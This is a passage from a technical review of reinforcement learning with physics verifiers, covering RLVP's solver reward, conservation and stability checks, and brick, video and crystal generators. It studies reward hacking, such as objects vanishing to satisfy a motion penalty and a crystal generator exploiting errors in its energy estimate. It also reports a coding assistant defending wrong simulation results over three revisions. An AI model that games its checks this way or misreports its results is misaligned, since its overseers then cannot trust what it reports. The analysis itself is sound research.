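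*Can vision language models learn intuitive physics from interaction?* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning while they acted in a simulated environment. The models got better at the task they practiced but did not develop physical intuitions that carried over to new contexts.

### Right numbers from wrong steps

Some of Sim2Reason's published solutions show clear improvement after training. In an Olympiad problem from 2005, a satellite in a circular orbit gets a push towards the Earth, at right angles to its motion. The untrained model subtracts the orbital speed and the speed from the push, while the trained model correctly combines them as the sides of a right triangle and finds the push needed to escape.

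Another published success contains arithmetic errors. A small mass moving at 5 metres per second hits a pivoted bar and bounces off, with no energy lost in the collision. The trained model writes the right equations but then states that the bar turns at 5.0 radians per second and that the mass moves at 5 − 1.33 × 5.0 ≈ 4.30 metres per second. That expression equals −1.65. The equations give 6.98 radians per second for the bar and −4.30 metres per second for the mass, where the minus sign means that it bounces backwards. The question was multiple choice and 4.30 was one of the options, so the answer counts as right. The earlier web page discusses what appears to be the same problem and states that arithmetic mistakes "largely vanish" after training.

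In training, such a solution would earn the full reward despite its false step. Bad arithmetic rarely gives the right number across many different problems, so this should matter less than a shortcut that always works. Hage and Buehler propose rewarding intermediate steps, such as choosing the right equations, which would require a checker that can read those steps.

### When the simulator is wrong

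BeamPERL's answers are exact, but a simulator's are approximate because it calculates motion in small time steps. A ball falling from rest for one second should fall 4.905 metres. A simple simulator that updates the speed and then the position every hundredth of a second gets 4.954 metres, which is 1% too far. A checker that used this result with a tolerance of less than 1% would reject the correct answer. Smaller steps reduce the error but take more computing time.

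Collisions can magnify such errors. If two blocks meet slightly too early in the simulation, every later position is a little off, and the answer to a question about the moment of impact may use the velocity from before the collision instead of after it. Many simulators also let objects sink into each other slightly on contact, or let a block creep down a slope where friction should hold it still. The filter for sudden jumps in acceleration would not detect a slow creep.

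*PhysEvolve* (2026), a later project on training with simulators, treats reliance on a single run as a weakness and compares it with its own method. Running each scene several times with smaller time steps or slightly different starting conditions would at least show which answers are unstable.

Repeated runs can't reveal an error that all of them share, such as an unrealistic model of friction. Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that a simulator's assumptions may not hold in the real world. Olympiad problems are a poor test of those assumptions because they also assume smooth surfaces, weightless strings and perfectly rigid bodies. Only a comparison with measurements would show whether the trained models predict the behavior of real objects any better.

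## Equation solvers graded by accuracy: RLVP

Sim2Reason relied on an existing simulator, partly because the models' own simulation code often failed to run or got the physics wrong. In July 2026, Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues introduced RLVP, a method for training models to write such code, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*. RLVP runs each program and gives a higher reward the closer the output is to a reference solution. Small models became much better at the eight families of equations they were trained on, and somewhat better at a few others. However, the reward measures agreement with the reference rather than with the equation, and for one family the reference seems to be several per cent off.

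### How a solver can run and still be wrong

A partial differential equation relates the rates at which a quantity changes in time and in space. For the temperature u along a metal rod, the equation is

u_t = ν u_xx

where u_t is the rate of change over time, u_xx is the curvature of the temperature profile, and ν measures how well the rod conducts heat. Few such equations have a formula as their solution. Engineers therefore use numerical solvers, which are programs that calculate approximate values on a grid of points, one time step after another.

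A simple solver for the rod replaces each temperature u with u + r × (left − 2u + right), where left and right are the neighbouring temperatures and r depends on ν, the time step and the spacing of the points. With r = 0.25, a point at 100 degrees between two points at 0 falls to 50, and each neighbour rises to 25. If a bug halves r, the point falls only to 75 and each neighbour rises to 12.5. The program still runs and the numbers look plausible, but the rod cools too slowly. Other solvers mishandle the ends of the rod, or take time steps so long that small errors grow. Even a program that always returned the starting temperatures would run without an error.

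Current models have this problem in practice. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can write solvers with professional software libraries. It found that with one library, Firedrake, 40.2% of the programs from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ran but missed the accuracy target, while 32.4% passed every test.

### From imitation to hidden test cases

RLVP's eight families range from a wave moving at constant speed (advection) to water seeping through porous ground (Darcy flow) and the motion of an incompressible fluid (the Navier–Stokes equations). Cai and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters as follows:

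1. They collected 71 standard solvers, between 6 and 18 for each family, and fine-tuned the model on 2,048 examples of a prompt with a suitable solver.
2. In the reinforcement learning stage, the prompt states the equation and the required inputs and outputs, but not which numerical method to use.
3. The model writes eight programs, and the training program runs them on hidden cases with various grids, coefficients and starting conditions.
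4. GRPO compares the eight rewards, with a small KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

The imitation stage is necessary because the two smaller models could not solve any of the test cases before it, so GRPO would have had little to learn from.

### A score from a random tolerance

The reward for a program on one case is

R = V × exp(−e/0.05) × exp(−d/2)

V equals 1 if the program runs, returns an array of the right shape and produces only finite numbers, and 0 otherwise. The error e is the size of the difference between the program's solution and the reference, divided by the size of the reference. The last factor depends on d, a comparison of how well the two solutions satisfy the equation.

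An ordinary checker would accept any program whose error is below a fixed tolerance. But a reasonable tolerance for one equation or grid can be too strict for another, so Cai and colleagues treat the tolerance as random and use the probability that the program passes. Their formula follows from a simple assumption. Split the error e into n equal slices, and suppose that a tolerance which has outlasted the earlier slices has a chance of e/(nT) of running out in the next one. The chance that it outlasts all n is

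(1 − e/(nT))^n

which approaches exp(−e/T) as n grows. This is the exponential distribution, and T is the average tolerance, which the paper sets at 0.05. The training program never actually draws a tolerance, since it can use the formula directly.

This derivation gives the score a clear meaning, but it doesn't show that the exponential is the best choice, because any score that falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the error grows is the chance of passing under some distribution of tolerances. The value of T probably matters more. With T at 0.05, training is more lenient than the final test, which requires an error of at most 0.01, where error is measured as a share of the reference's range of values. A program with an error of 0.02 would fail that test but still get an accuracy factor of 0.67 in training.

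For example, suppose one solver has an error of 0.001 and another has an error of 0.05, with d at 0.1 and 0.5:

| | Accurate solver | Rough solver |
|---|---|---|
| Error e | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy factor, exp(−e/0.05) | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| Residual mismatch d | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Residual factor, exp(−d/2) | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Reward | 0.93 | 0.29 |

A gate alone would give both solvers a reward of 1.

The score gives much less guidance when every program is far off, because an error of 1 makes the accuracy factor about two billionths. *Internalizing Geometric Law* (2026) describes a similar problem in geometry, where one badly violated constraint could reduce the whole reward to nearly zero even if the rest of the drawing was right. Imitating good solvers first reduces this problem for RLVP.

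### Why the residual is compared and not minimized

Substituting a proposed solution into the equation and moving every term to one side leaves the residual, which is zero for an exact solution. For the rod, the residual is u_t − ν u_xx. A program can calculate it without a reference solution, so an obvious option is to reward the smallest possible residual.

However, a program must estimate slopes and curvatures from grid values, and these estimates are slightly off. For a sine wave that spans 32 grid points, the standard curvature estimate is about 0.3% too small. Even the exact solution therefore has a nonzero residual on the grid. Pushing the residual to zero would favour solutions that fit the checker's approximation better than the exact solution does.

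A wrong solution can also have zero residual. A rod at zero degrees everywhere satisfies the heat equation, whatever its starting temperature was. *Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling* (2022) points out that zero solves every homogeneous equation, meaning one without a source term. That paper concerns neural networks that output the solution directly and learn by minimizing the residual. Such networks can reach a very small residual while their output is still far from the true solution, as *ProPINN* (2025) also reports. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, plotted the residual of failed networks and found it small at the training points but not between them.

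RLVP therefore compares the overall size of the program's residual, ρ, with that of the reference, ρ*:

d = |ρ − ρ*| / ρ*

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If ρ* is 0.02 and ρ is 0.03, d is 0.5. A program with no residual has d = 1, so its residual factor is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. This penalty is mild, and most of the penalty on the all-zero solution comes from the accuracy factor. A residual that is too large can lower the residual factor much further. At ten times the reference's residual, d is 9 and the factor is 0.01.

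### Results on the eight known families

The model wrote eight programs for each family, and Cai and colleagues ran each one on a fixed set of cases, 143 in all. A program solved a case if its error was at most 0.01. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the same prompts without training for the task.

| Model | Pass@1 before training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Share of runs with valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
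| 3 billion parameters | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 14 billion parameters | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | (not trained) | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The gains combine the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning. Claude's programs ran successfully about as often as those of the 7-billion-parameter model, so the gap in pass@1 comes from what the programs calculated.

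The best programs from all three trained models were about equally accurate, with a typical error of 0.0006. On several equations their errors agreed to two or three digits, which suggests that the programs used the same methods from the solver collection. The largest model wrote working programs more reliably, but its programs were mostly no more accurate.

Navier–Stokes was the main exception. The two smaller models solved none of its cases, while the largest had a pass@1 of 0.62. None of the 3-billion-parameter model's programs ran. Solving this equation takes a long program, because each time step has to update the velocity and then find a pressure that keeps the fluid from being compressed. The paper prints the 7-billion-parameter model's best attempt, which has an error of 33%. In the part that should account for viscosity, the program calculates how each velocity differs from its neighbours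 but never uses the result.

The comparison with Claude has several weaknesses. Each pass@1 figure rests on only 64 programs. The results also depend on the pass mark, which Claude's best advection programs narrowly missed with a median error of 0.013. Sonnet 4.5 is also no longer a leading model. On the main part of *PDEAgent-Bench*, GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed between 46% and 54% of the tasks with one attempt per task. That test uses other problems and libraries, so these figures don't show how the newer models would compare with RLVP's.

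### Ten unseen equations

Cai and colleagues also tested the models on ten equations that appeared in neither stage of training. Some combine parts of known equations, such as advection with reaction and diffusion, and others contain new terms.

| Model | Pass@1 after imitation | Pass@1 after RLVP | Pass@8 after imitation | Pass@8 after RLVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
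| 7 billion parameters | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 14 billion parameters | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The 7-billion-parameter model gives the best evidence of transfer. Its pass@8 rose from 0 to 1 on both the heat equation and advection–reaction–diffusion. To solve the latter, it combined a method it had practised on Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, with a new reaction term. But it lost the ability to solve the Korteweg–De Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water. Before any training, it solved 56% of those cases within eight attempts, and afterwards it solved none.

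The largest model's average gain in pass@1 comes entirely from one equation, Gray–Scott, where the score rose from 0.25 to 1.00. The average over the other nine was 0.12 both before and after reinforcement learning. On two-dimensional advection, the model found an essentially exact solver after imitation but solved no cases after RLVP. Cai and colleagues reasonably call the transfer selective. With only eight programs per equation, some of these changes must also be due to chance.

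### Does measuring accuracy help?

To find out, Cai and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with the gate alone and with the gate times the accuracy factor, leaving out the residual factor in both runs:

| Reward | Pass@1, known equations | Pass@1, unseen equations | Median error, known equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate only | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.0010 |
| Gate and accuracy | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.0006 |

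The gate-only result on known equations is surprisingly good, since a program that returned only zeros would also earn the full reward. This is probably because the model had already learned accurate methods by imitation, so most of its programs that ran were also roughly right. But on unseen equations, the gate-only model did no better than the model trained by imitation alone.

Adding the accuracy factor probably helps, since results improved on both sets of equations. But the difference on known equations is about eight programs out of 64. The experiment also can't show that a graded score is better than a pass-or-fail one, because the gate doesn't measure accuracy. That would require a comparison with a reward of 1 for an error below 0.01 and 0 otherwise. In chess, this kind of all-or-nothing reward worked well once a model often found the right move.

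It is even less clear whether the residual factor helps. With the full reward, the same model had a pass@1 of 0.68 on known equations and 0.11 on unseen ones, about the same as without the factor. Its pass@8 on unseen equations was 0.57 with the factor and 0.33 without it.

### Too accurate on Darcy flow

On Darcy flow, the best programs of the two smaller models differed from the reference by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, roughly the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, and the largest model's best program matched it exactly. No solver on such a coarse grid gets that close to the true solution. In a separate test with a known answer, the paper's own Darcy method had an error of 0.00028 on a grid of 32 by 32 cells. Differences this small therefore mean that the programs solved the same approximate equations as the reference.

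According to the paper, all eight Darcy solvers in the collection divide the ground into cells the same way and differ only in how they solve the resulting equations. The 7-billion-parameter model's published program closely matches one of them, including its back-up procedure. The model had learned the reference's method by imitation, and the reward then reinforced it.

The published program also appears to contain a mistake. The water pressure is zero at the edge of the square, and the first grid point lies half a cell inside the edge, but the program treats it as a full cell inside. On a 32 by 32 grid, it therefore solves the equation for a square 33/32 times the correct width. With uniform ground, the pressure is proportional to the width squared, so the result in the middle is about (33/32)² = 1.063 times the right value. Because the program agrees with the reference to about 15 digits,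 the reference must contain the same error. The paper's separate accuracy test would have exposed an error of this size, so that test presumably used a different version of the method.

If so, a correct program fails, because a 6% difference from the reference would reduce its accuracy factor to exp(−1.2), or 0.30, and it would miss the 1% pass mark. None of the six prompted models solved any Darcy case, although every Darcy program from Claude and from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ran. The two models' best programs had the same median error, 10.8%, which suggests that both used the same reasonable grid and that the reference uses a different one. The prompt doesn't specify where the grid points lie, so the models couldn't determine the reference grid from it.

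Diffusion–sorption, which describes a dissolved substance spreading through soil, shows a similar pattern. According to the paper, the concentration has zero slope at the right-hand end, so nothing should flow out there. But if the concentration near that end is 0.5 everywhere, the published program treats the point just beyond it as 0, and the substance drains away. Yet the program's median error is only 0.0003, so the reference probably treats that point the same way. Claude and GPT-OSS-120B again had identical errors, 5.35%, and solved no cases.

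With both families excluded, pass@1 is 0.57, 0.65 and 0.85 for the three trained models and 0.32 for Claude. The trained models still score much higher, but the original comparison partly measures knowledge of the reference's conventions.

Researchers who reconstruct hidden objects from measurements call this kind of test an inverse crime, which Wirgin (2004) explains in *The inverse crime* as using the same model to create the test data and to analyse them. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, on imaging the inside of a body with electric currents, recommends creating test data with an independent solver, or at least on a much finer grid that isn't just a subdivision of the original one. *AdjointFlow* (2026) follows similar advice by testing on data from solvers of a different order of accuracy. RLVP could similarly calculate its Darcy references on a finer grid with another method.

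### Learning the reference's errors

Even a correctly written reference is only approximate. In *CodePDE*, Li, Marwah and colleagues (2025) had models write solvers and then improve them using their measured error against benchmark data. The exact solution for advection is known, because the wave moves without changing shape. That solution had an error of 0.00103 against the benchmark data, while many of the improved programs had an error of 0.00097. Unless the exact solution was implemented slightly wrong, those programs came closer to the benchmark by matching some of its errors.

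Ignoring the residual factor, RLVP would give the exact solution a reward of 0.9796 and the other solution 0.9807. GRPO magnifies this small difference, as it did the chess network's small errors. If seven rollouts give the exact solution and one gives the other, each exact rollout has an advantage of −0.38 and the other rollout has +2.65. Training can therefore push a model towards the reference's particular errors once all the model's programs are good.

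The effect is probably larger where the grid is too coarse for the solution. Burgers' equation with low viscosity produces fronts much narrower than the grid spacing, and each solver smears them out differently. All three trained models and two of the prompted models solved exactly 75% of the Burgers cases within eight attempts. The cases use four viscosities, so these models may all have failed at the lowest one, where disagreeing with the reference by more than 1% doesn't necessarily make a program worse.

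One remedy is to give equal rewards to all programs whose error is smaller than the reference's. *PDEAgent-Bench* uses a similar rule in its tests. It takes the reference from an exact formula or a high-accuracy calculation, measures the error of a separate ordinary solver, and accepts any program with up to ten times that error. If the ordinary solver is off by 0.0003, programs with errors of 0.0001 and 0.003 both pass.

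Some checks need no reference solution. Li and colleagues run a program on finer and finer grids and test whether its results converge. This finds many faulty solvers, but a program that solves the wrong equation can also converge, like the one that cools the rod at half the correct rate. The review *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026) describes a partly automated way to verify both that the code carries out a numerical method and that the method fits the equation. That would catch the slow-cooling program, but it takes far more work than comparing two arrays of numbers.

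## Conservation laws and stability limits as rewards

Many problems have no reference solution, and those that exist can contain mistakes. A checker can instead test a property that every correct result must have. For example, the energy of a frictionless spring should stay constant, a cooling rod should never get hotter than it was at the start, and a tower of bricks should not fall apart. However, many wrong results also pass these tests, including some in which nothing changes.

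There is very little direct evidence about language models trained on conservation tests alone. Cai and colleagues included a test of the equation in RLVP's reward, but combined it with a comparison to a reference. The closest other cases are models that produce videos, animations, brick structures and crystals. Most of them needed extra reward terms to rule out degenerate solutions, which satisfy the test without doing the task.

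### An oscillator with constant energy

In suitable units, a weight on a frictionless spring has acceleration −x and energy (x² + v²)/2, where x is its position and v is its velocity. If released from x = 1, it follows x = cos t.

The simplest integration method, Euler's method, updates position and velocity using their values at the start of each time step h. This multiplies the energy by 1 + h² every step. With h = 0.01, the energy grows by 10.5% over 1,000 steps (1.0001^1000 ≈ 1.105), so a checker with a tolerance of 1% rejects the program. The program would pass if the test stopped after 99 steps, when the gain is just under 1%. Using the new velocity to update the position keeps the energy within about 0.5% of its starting value however long the run.

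So the test distinguishes a bad method from a better one, but a wrong answer can still pass it. Suppose a program returns the position cos(1.2t) and the velocity −sin(1.2t). Their squares always add up to 1, so the energy is constant even though the frequency is 20% too high. After 1,000 steps the program puts the weight at 0.84 instead of −0.84. The checker can catch this by calculating the velocity from the positions, because the energy then varies by up to 44%.

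Even then, a program that always returns x = 1 and v = 0 earns the full reward, and it is easier to write than a working solver. The checker could catch it by starting the weight at x = 0 with a velocity of 1, because the positions would then show no motion and therefore no energy.

The opposite problem arises when the environment itself enforces the conservation law, because a penalty for violating it is then always zero and gives the learner no signal. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) points this out and instead rewards progress towards a target energy, such as the energy a pendulum needs to swing upright.

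### An instability that starts small

The rod solver from the RLVP example, which replaces each temperature u with u + r × (left − 2u + right), is stable only if the step ratio r is at most 0.5. Suppose r is 0.6 and the temperatures contain a small zigzag error, +e at one point, −e at the next, and so on. At a point with +e, the error becomes e + 0.6 × (−4e) = −1.4e. Every step therefore flips the error's sign and makes it 1.4 times as large. Starting from a millionth of a degree, it grows like this:

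| Steps | Error in degrees |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0008 |
| 40 | 0.7 |
| 60 | 586 |

A 20-step test shows no problem. Rounding errors are usually much smaller than a millionth, and an error of 10⁻¹⁴ would take 96 steps to grow to one degree.

A different starting condition reveals the fault after one step. If one point is at 100 degrees and the rest are at 0, the hot point falls to 100 − 0.6 × 200 = −20 degrees and its neighbours rise to 60. Heat flow can't make any part of the rod colder than the coldest part was at the start.

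A conservation test would miss this, because −20 + 60 + 60 is still 100. In an insulated rod the errors cancel, so the total stays correct even when they reach hundreds of degrees. Temperature limits miss other errors. The slow-cooling rod from the RLVP example, where a bug halves r, passes both tests.

| Wrong result | Conservation test | Limits on values | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
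| Oscillator 20% too fast | passes | passes | a reference solution, or velocities calculated from positions |
| Weight that never moves | passes | passes | a reference solution, or a start with some velocity |
| Rod with r = 0.6 | passes | passes if the run is short | a longer run, or a start with a sharp jump |
| Rod with half the correct r | passes | passes | a reference solution |

### The same gap in real simulations

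*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes errors of both kinds in a case without reinforcement learning. A beginner used AI coding assistants to simulate a reactor that grows graphene, a single layer of carbon, on copper foil. In some versions, an equation that ignored changes in gas density made methane seem to run out, just as if a real chemical reaction were consuming it. Switching off the reaction exposes this error, because the methane level should then be the same everywhere.

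Other errors made graphene cover the foil about 200 times too fast. The final stage required that coverage stay between 0 and 1, that the methane flowing in and out balance to within 0.3%, and that switching off the reaction restore the earlier result. None of these requirements directly measures how fast the graphene grows. The assistant defended its wrong results with physical arguments through three revisions.

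One alternative is to check the equations in the code. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for MOOSE, the software used in the graphene project. Each component of a MOOSE input file adds a known term to the equation, so a program can assemble the whole equation from the file without running the simulation. The checker accepted all 962 harmless rewrites of expert files. It flagged 1,286 of 1,313 changes that altered the physics and accepted none of the other 27.

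In a smaller test, 56 of 63 outputs that failed the check differed from the reference solution by more than 1%, compared with 6 of 48 that passed. A check like this could catch a wrong coefficient, such as the one that makes the rod cool too slowly. But somebody has to state the intended equation correctly. If a language model derives it from the user's request and misreads the request, the check can lead to code with the same mistake.

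### Objects that vanish to satisfy Newton

The clearest example of a degenerate solution comes from a video generator, not a language model. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, wanted objects in generated videos to fall, fly and slide realistically. Their method, NewtonRewards, estimates how many pixels an object moves between frames. Under constant forces this number changes by the same amount each time, so the method penalizes the square of

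next − 2 × current + previous

An object that moves 2, 4 and then 6 pixels gets no penalty, because 6 − 8 + 2 = 0. There is also no penalty for an object that moves 2, 3 and then 4 pixels, which has half the acceleration, or for one that stays still. With this penalty alone, the generator drifted towards zero motion, and objects disappeared from the videos.

Le and colleagues therefore added what they call a mass-conservation reward. It doesn't measure mass. It compares the visual features of the generated frames with those of a physically simulated video, so it is a comparison with a reference. The changes relative to the model before this training were:

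| Training | Position error | Overlap with the true object | Acceleration error | Average improvement on five measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | −12.4% | +14.8% | −8.5% | 9.75% |
| Motion term only | −3.9% | +5.6% | −23.8% | 8.10% |
| "Mass" term only | +1.0% | +3.8% | +0.2% | 0.25% |

The version in which objects vanish has the lowest acceleration error and an average almost as good as the full method's. The objects presumably vanished in only some of the videos, but the averages would not have shown the problem.

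### Animations judged by eye

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, did train language models, on a task they call SimuScene. The model reads a description of a physical scene and writes Python code that animates it. The training program runs the code, and three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, watch the video. They answer 4 to 12 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particle visibly slows down as it spirals upwards. The reward is 1 if every answer is yes by majority vote, and 0 otherwise. A fourth vision-language model scores the final test. The results, in percent, were:

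| Model and measure | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, playable video | 0.2 | 30.0 | 81.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, all questions passed | 0.0 | 4.4 | 11.1 |
| 32 billion parameters, at least one of eight attempts passed | 30.5 | 43.1 | 72.2 |

The smaller model seems to have learned mainly to produce videos that play. Among its playable videos, 15% passed after imitation and 14% after reinforcement learning, though some of the newly playable videos may show harder scenes. The larger model's animations improved. Where all three versions produced a playable video, 23% passed before training, 24% after imitation and 44% after reinforcement learning.

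Two people rated 2,136 videos to measure the test judge's errors. The judge accepted 8% of the videos they rejected and rejected 20% of the videos they accepted. A judge that read the code without seeing the video rejected 65% of the good videos.

People also confirmed the smaller model's gain. They passed 6.1% of its outputs after imitation and 15.8% after reinforcement learning. This is better evidence against reward hacking than the reported 88.7% agreement between people and the judge, because a judge that rejected every output would have agreed with people about 84% of the time.

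But people watching a video can't easily detect a frequency that is 20% too high, and the study aims only for motion that looks plausible. One published scene describes a ball that leaves a 1.2-metre-high ramp horizontally and lands 1.6 seconds later. A real ball would land after about half a second. An animation that follows the description needs gravity about a tenth as strong as the Earth's, so a numerical check of free fall would reject it.

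### Bricks that hold together

Toy bricks provide more direct evidence that a language model can learn physical stability. An earlier system, described in *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text* (2025), calculates the forces on each brick while it generates a structure, and removes bricks if the structure is unstable. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation*, instead trained a model with 2 billion parameters to get the structure right in one pass. The model receives a list of the unit cubes that a shape should fill and writes a list of bricks. After supervised fine-tuning, they applied GRPO with a reward made up of four parts:

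- −2 for each cube that more than one brick occupies, down to −10
- up to 5 for overlap with the target shape
- up to 3 for the share of upper bricks that rest on at least two bricks
- up to 2 for the share of the structure that is connected to its main part on the ground

The last two parts count only if no bricks collide. The test results were:

| Training | Structures without collisions | Overlap with target | Connected share | Upper bricks resting on two or more | Bricks per structure |
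|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0% | 0.81 | 5% | 1% | 662 |
| All four rewards | 99% | 0.91 | 97% | 72% | 217 |
| Without the last two | 96% | 0.98 | 46% | 7% | 387 |

Without rewards for connection and support, the model filled the shape with many single-cube bricks. This gave the best overlap of all, but the structures fell apart.

The full reward can also favor a single brick over a nearly perfect structure. A structure with an overlap of 0.9 and three doubly occupied cubes gets 4.5 − 6 = −1.5, while a single brick on the ground gets about 2. Early in training, when every structure contains collisions, the model can therefore gain by leaving out bricks. The shape reward did fall at first, before recovering. The paper attributes the fall to the model exploring other layouts, but leaving out bricks could also explain it.

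None of the four parts calculates a force. The final model got a perfect stability score in a separate physics simulation, but the target shapes all came from stable structures, so matching them may have been enough to produce balance. For a top-heavy target, a structure that tips over could still earn nearly the full reward. Only 49% of the test structures formed a single piece, which is hard to reconcile with perfect stability unless the separate pieces stood on the ground by themselves.

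Other projects combine a validity test with a measure of performance. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025) trains a model to design vehicles for a physics game. The reward is the distance the machine travels, or zero if the machine is invalid. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scientific Modeling*, trained language models to write code for structural models of buildings. If the code runs, the largest part of the reward depends on how closely the building's natural period of vibration matches a known value, so this reward also relies on a reference.

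### Crystals with low energy

A crystal is stable if no mixture of other materials with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The difference between its energy and that of the lowest-energy mixture known is called the energy above the hull, measured in electronvolts (eV) per atom. Density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation, estimates this difference accurately but slowly. A neural network called an interatomic potential gives an approximate value about 25 times faster.

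Xu, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *PLaID++*, used such a network to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes crystals as text. They used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of outputs by making the better one more probable relative to the worse one. (*CrystalReasoner* (2026) uses GRPO for a similar task.) Each round worked as follows:

1. The model wrote 10,000 crystals, plus 1,000 for each of seven types of symmetry.
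2. A network called eqV2 estimated their energies. Crystals at or below 0 eV counted as stable, those up to 0.08 eV as metastable, and the rest as unstable.
3. The model trained on pairs of a more stable and a less stable crystal, and on pairs that favoured new crystals or the requested symmetry.

The share of stable crystals rose from 7.2% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.3%. The share that were stable, new and different from one another rose from 3.6% to 7.7%. These figures come from a second network, eSEN, so the model could not have raised them just by exploiting eqV2's errors. In DFT calculations on 1,000 of the crystals, 19.1% were stable.

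In a comparison with DFT on crystals near the hull, 41% of those eqV2 classified as stable were unstable. At the looser threshold of 0.08 eV, only 8.5% of its acceptances were wrong, partly because most crystals in the sample were below that threshold. The published figures imply that eqV2 still accepted roughly one in seven of the crystals above it. Using both thresholds is a reasonable compromise, because the stricter one is closer to the goal and the looser one is more reliable.

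Rewarding stability can also make a model repeat itself. When the model listed the coordinates of every atom, the share of its crystals that were stable rose from 10.4% to 15.9% over three rounds, but the share that were stable, new and distinct fell from 2.9% to 1.7%. Describing crystals by their symmetry and sampling more randomly in later rounds prevented this.

Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, give a much fuller account of how a policy exploits a stability reward. Their generator is not a language model, but they trained it with GRPO. They had to change the reward several times:

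1. At first the reward kept rising as the estimated energy fell. The generator moved to compounds of lithium and oxygen whose energies the potential badly underestimated.
2. They stopped rewarding energies below the hull. The generator moved to compositions with few known competitors, where almost any crystal looks stable.
3. They excluded crystals with fewer than 12 known competitors from the update. An excluded crystal has an advantage of zero, which is better than the negative advantage of a below-average one. The excluded share grew from 19% to 58%, almost entirely through pure elements in new arrangements.
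4. They penalized pure elements.

Pure elements made up 53.5% of the supposed discoveries on a standard benchmark before the last change, and 0.4% after it. The benchmark counted a rearranged cell of magnesium as a new material. The share of outputs that were new, distinct and at least metastable rose from 13.4% before reinforcement learning to 45.5%. *CrystalGRPO* (2026) also limits the reward for very low energies and adds a comparison with the known structure.

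DFT agreed with the potential on 63 of 67 crystals with enough known competitors. It can't settle the other cases, because recalculating the energies doesn't fill in the missing competitors. Suppose a crystal has an energy of −1.00 eV per atom and its best competitor has −1.05, which puts the crystal 0.05 above the hull. If nobody has found that competitor and the next best has −0.98, the crystal appears stable. In the final model, 23.5% of the successes had fewer than 12 known competitors. Prakash and colleagues treat these as candidates, and suggest calculating the missing competitors before calling any candidate a discovery.

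## What different checker errors do to training

The developers of the crystal generator repaired its reward several times, and the generator kept finding new weaknesses. Other checkers make mistakes throughout training, but the model still learns. It is hard to predict which will happen in a real project, because nobody has the correct verdicts to compare with the checker's. Researchers have therefore chosen tasks with a reliable checker, added known errors to it, and measured what the model learned. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning down. False positives that the model can learn to trigger can halt its progress or leave it far worse than it was before training.

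### How random errors weaken the signal

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and on nothing else about the question or the output. A checker with random errors has two error rates: f, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and n, the share of right answers that it rejects. Together they give

J = 1 − f − n

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect checker has a J of 1 and a coin toss has a J of 0. J is negative if the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

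J matters because it is the average difference in reward between a right answer and a wrong one. A right answer earns 1 with probability 1 − n and a wrong answer earns 1 with probability f, so their average rewards differ by 1 − n − f, which is J. With a perfect checker the difference would be 1, so random errors multiply it by J. Subtracting the group's mean from both rewards leaves the difference unchanged. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation s, which the errors also change, so the average difference in advantage is J/s.

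Suppose a quarter of the rollouts in a large group are right, and the checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. J is then 0.7. The mean reward is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. The average advantages are:

| | Perfect checker | Checker with J = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1.73 | (0.9 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.08 |
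| Wrong answer | −0.58 | (0.2 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.36 |
| Difference | 2.31 | 1.45 |

The training signal is about 63% as strong as with a perfect checker, but it still favors right answers. Training reinforces an accepted wrong answer as much as an accepted right one, but this does little lasting harm because the checker rejects most similar wrong answers.

### Training at different values of J

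Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested this theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the results of the programming tests as the true verdicts and flipped some of them at random. Each run had 1,410 steps, groups of eight rollouts and no KL penalty. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The averages over five runs were:

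| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
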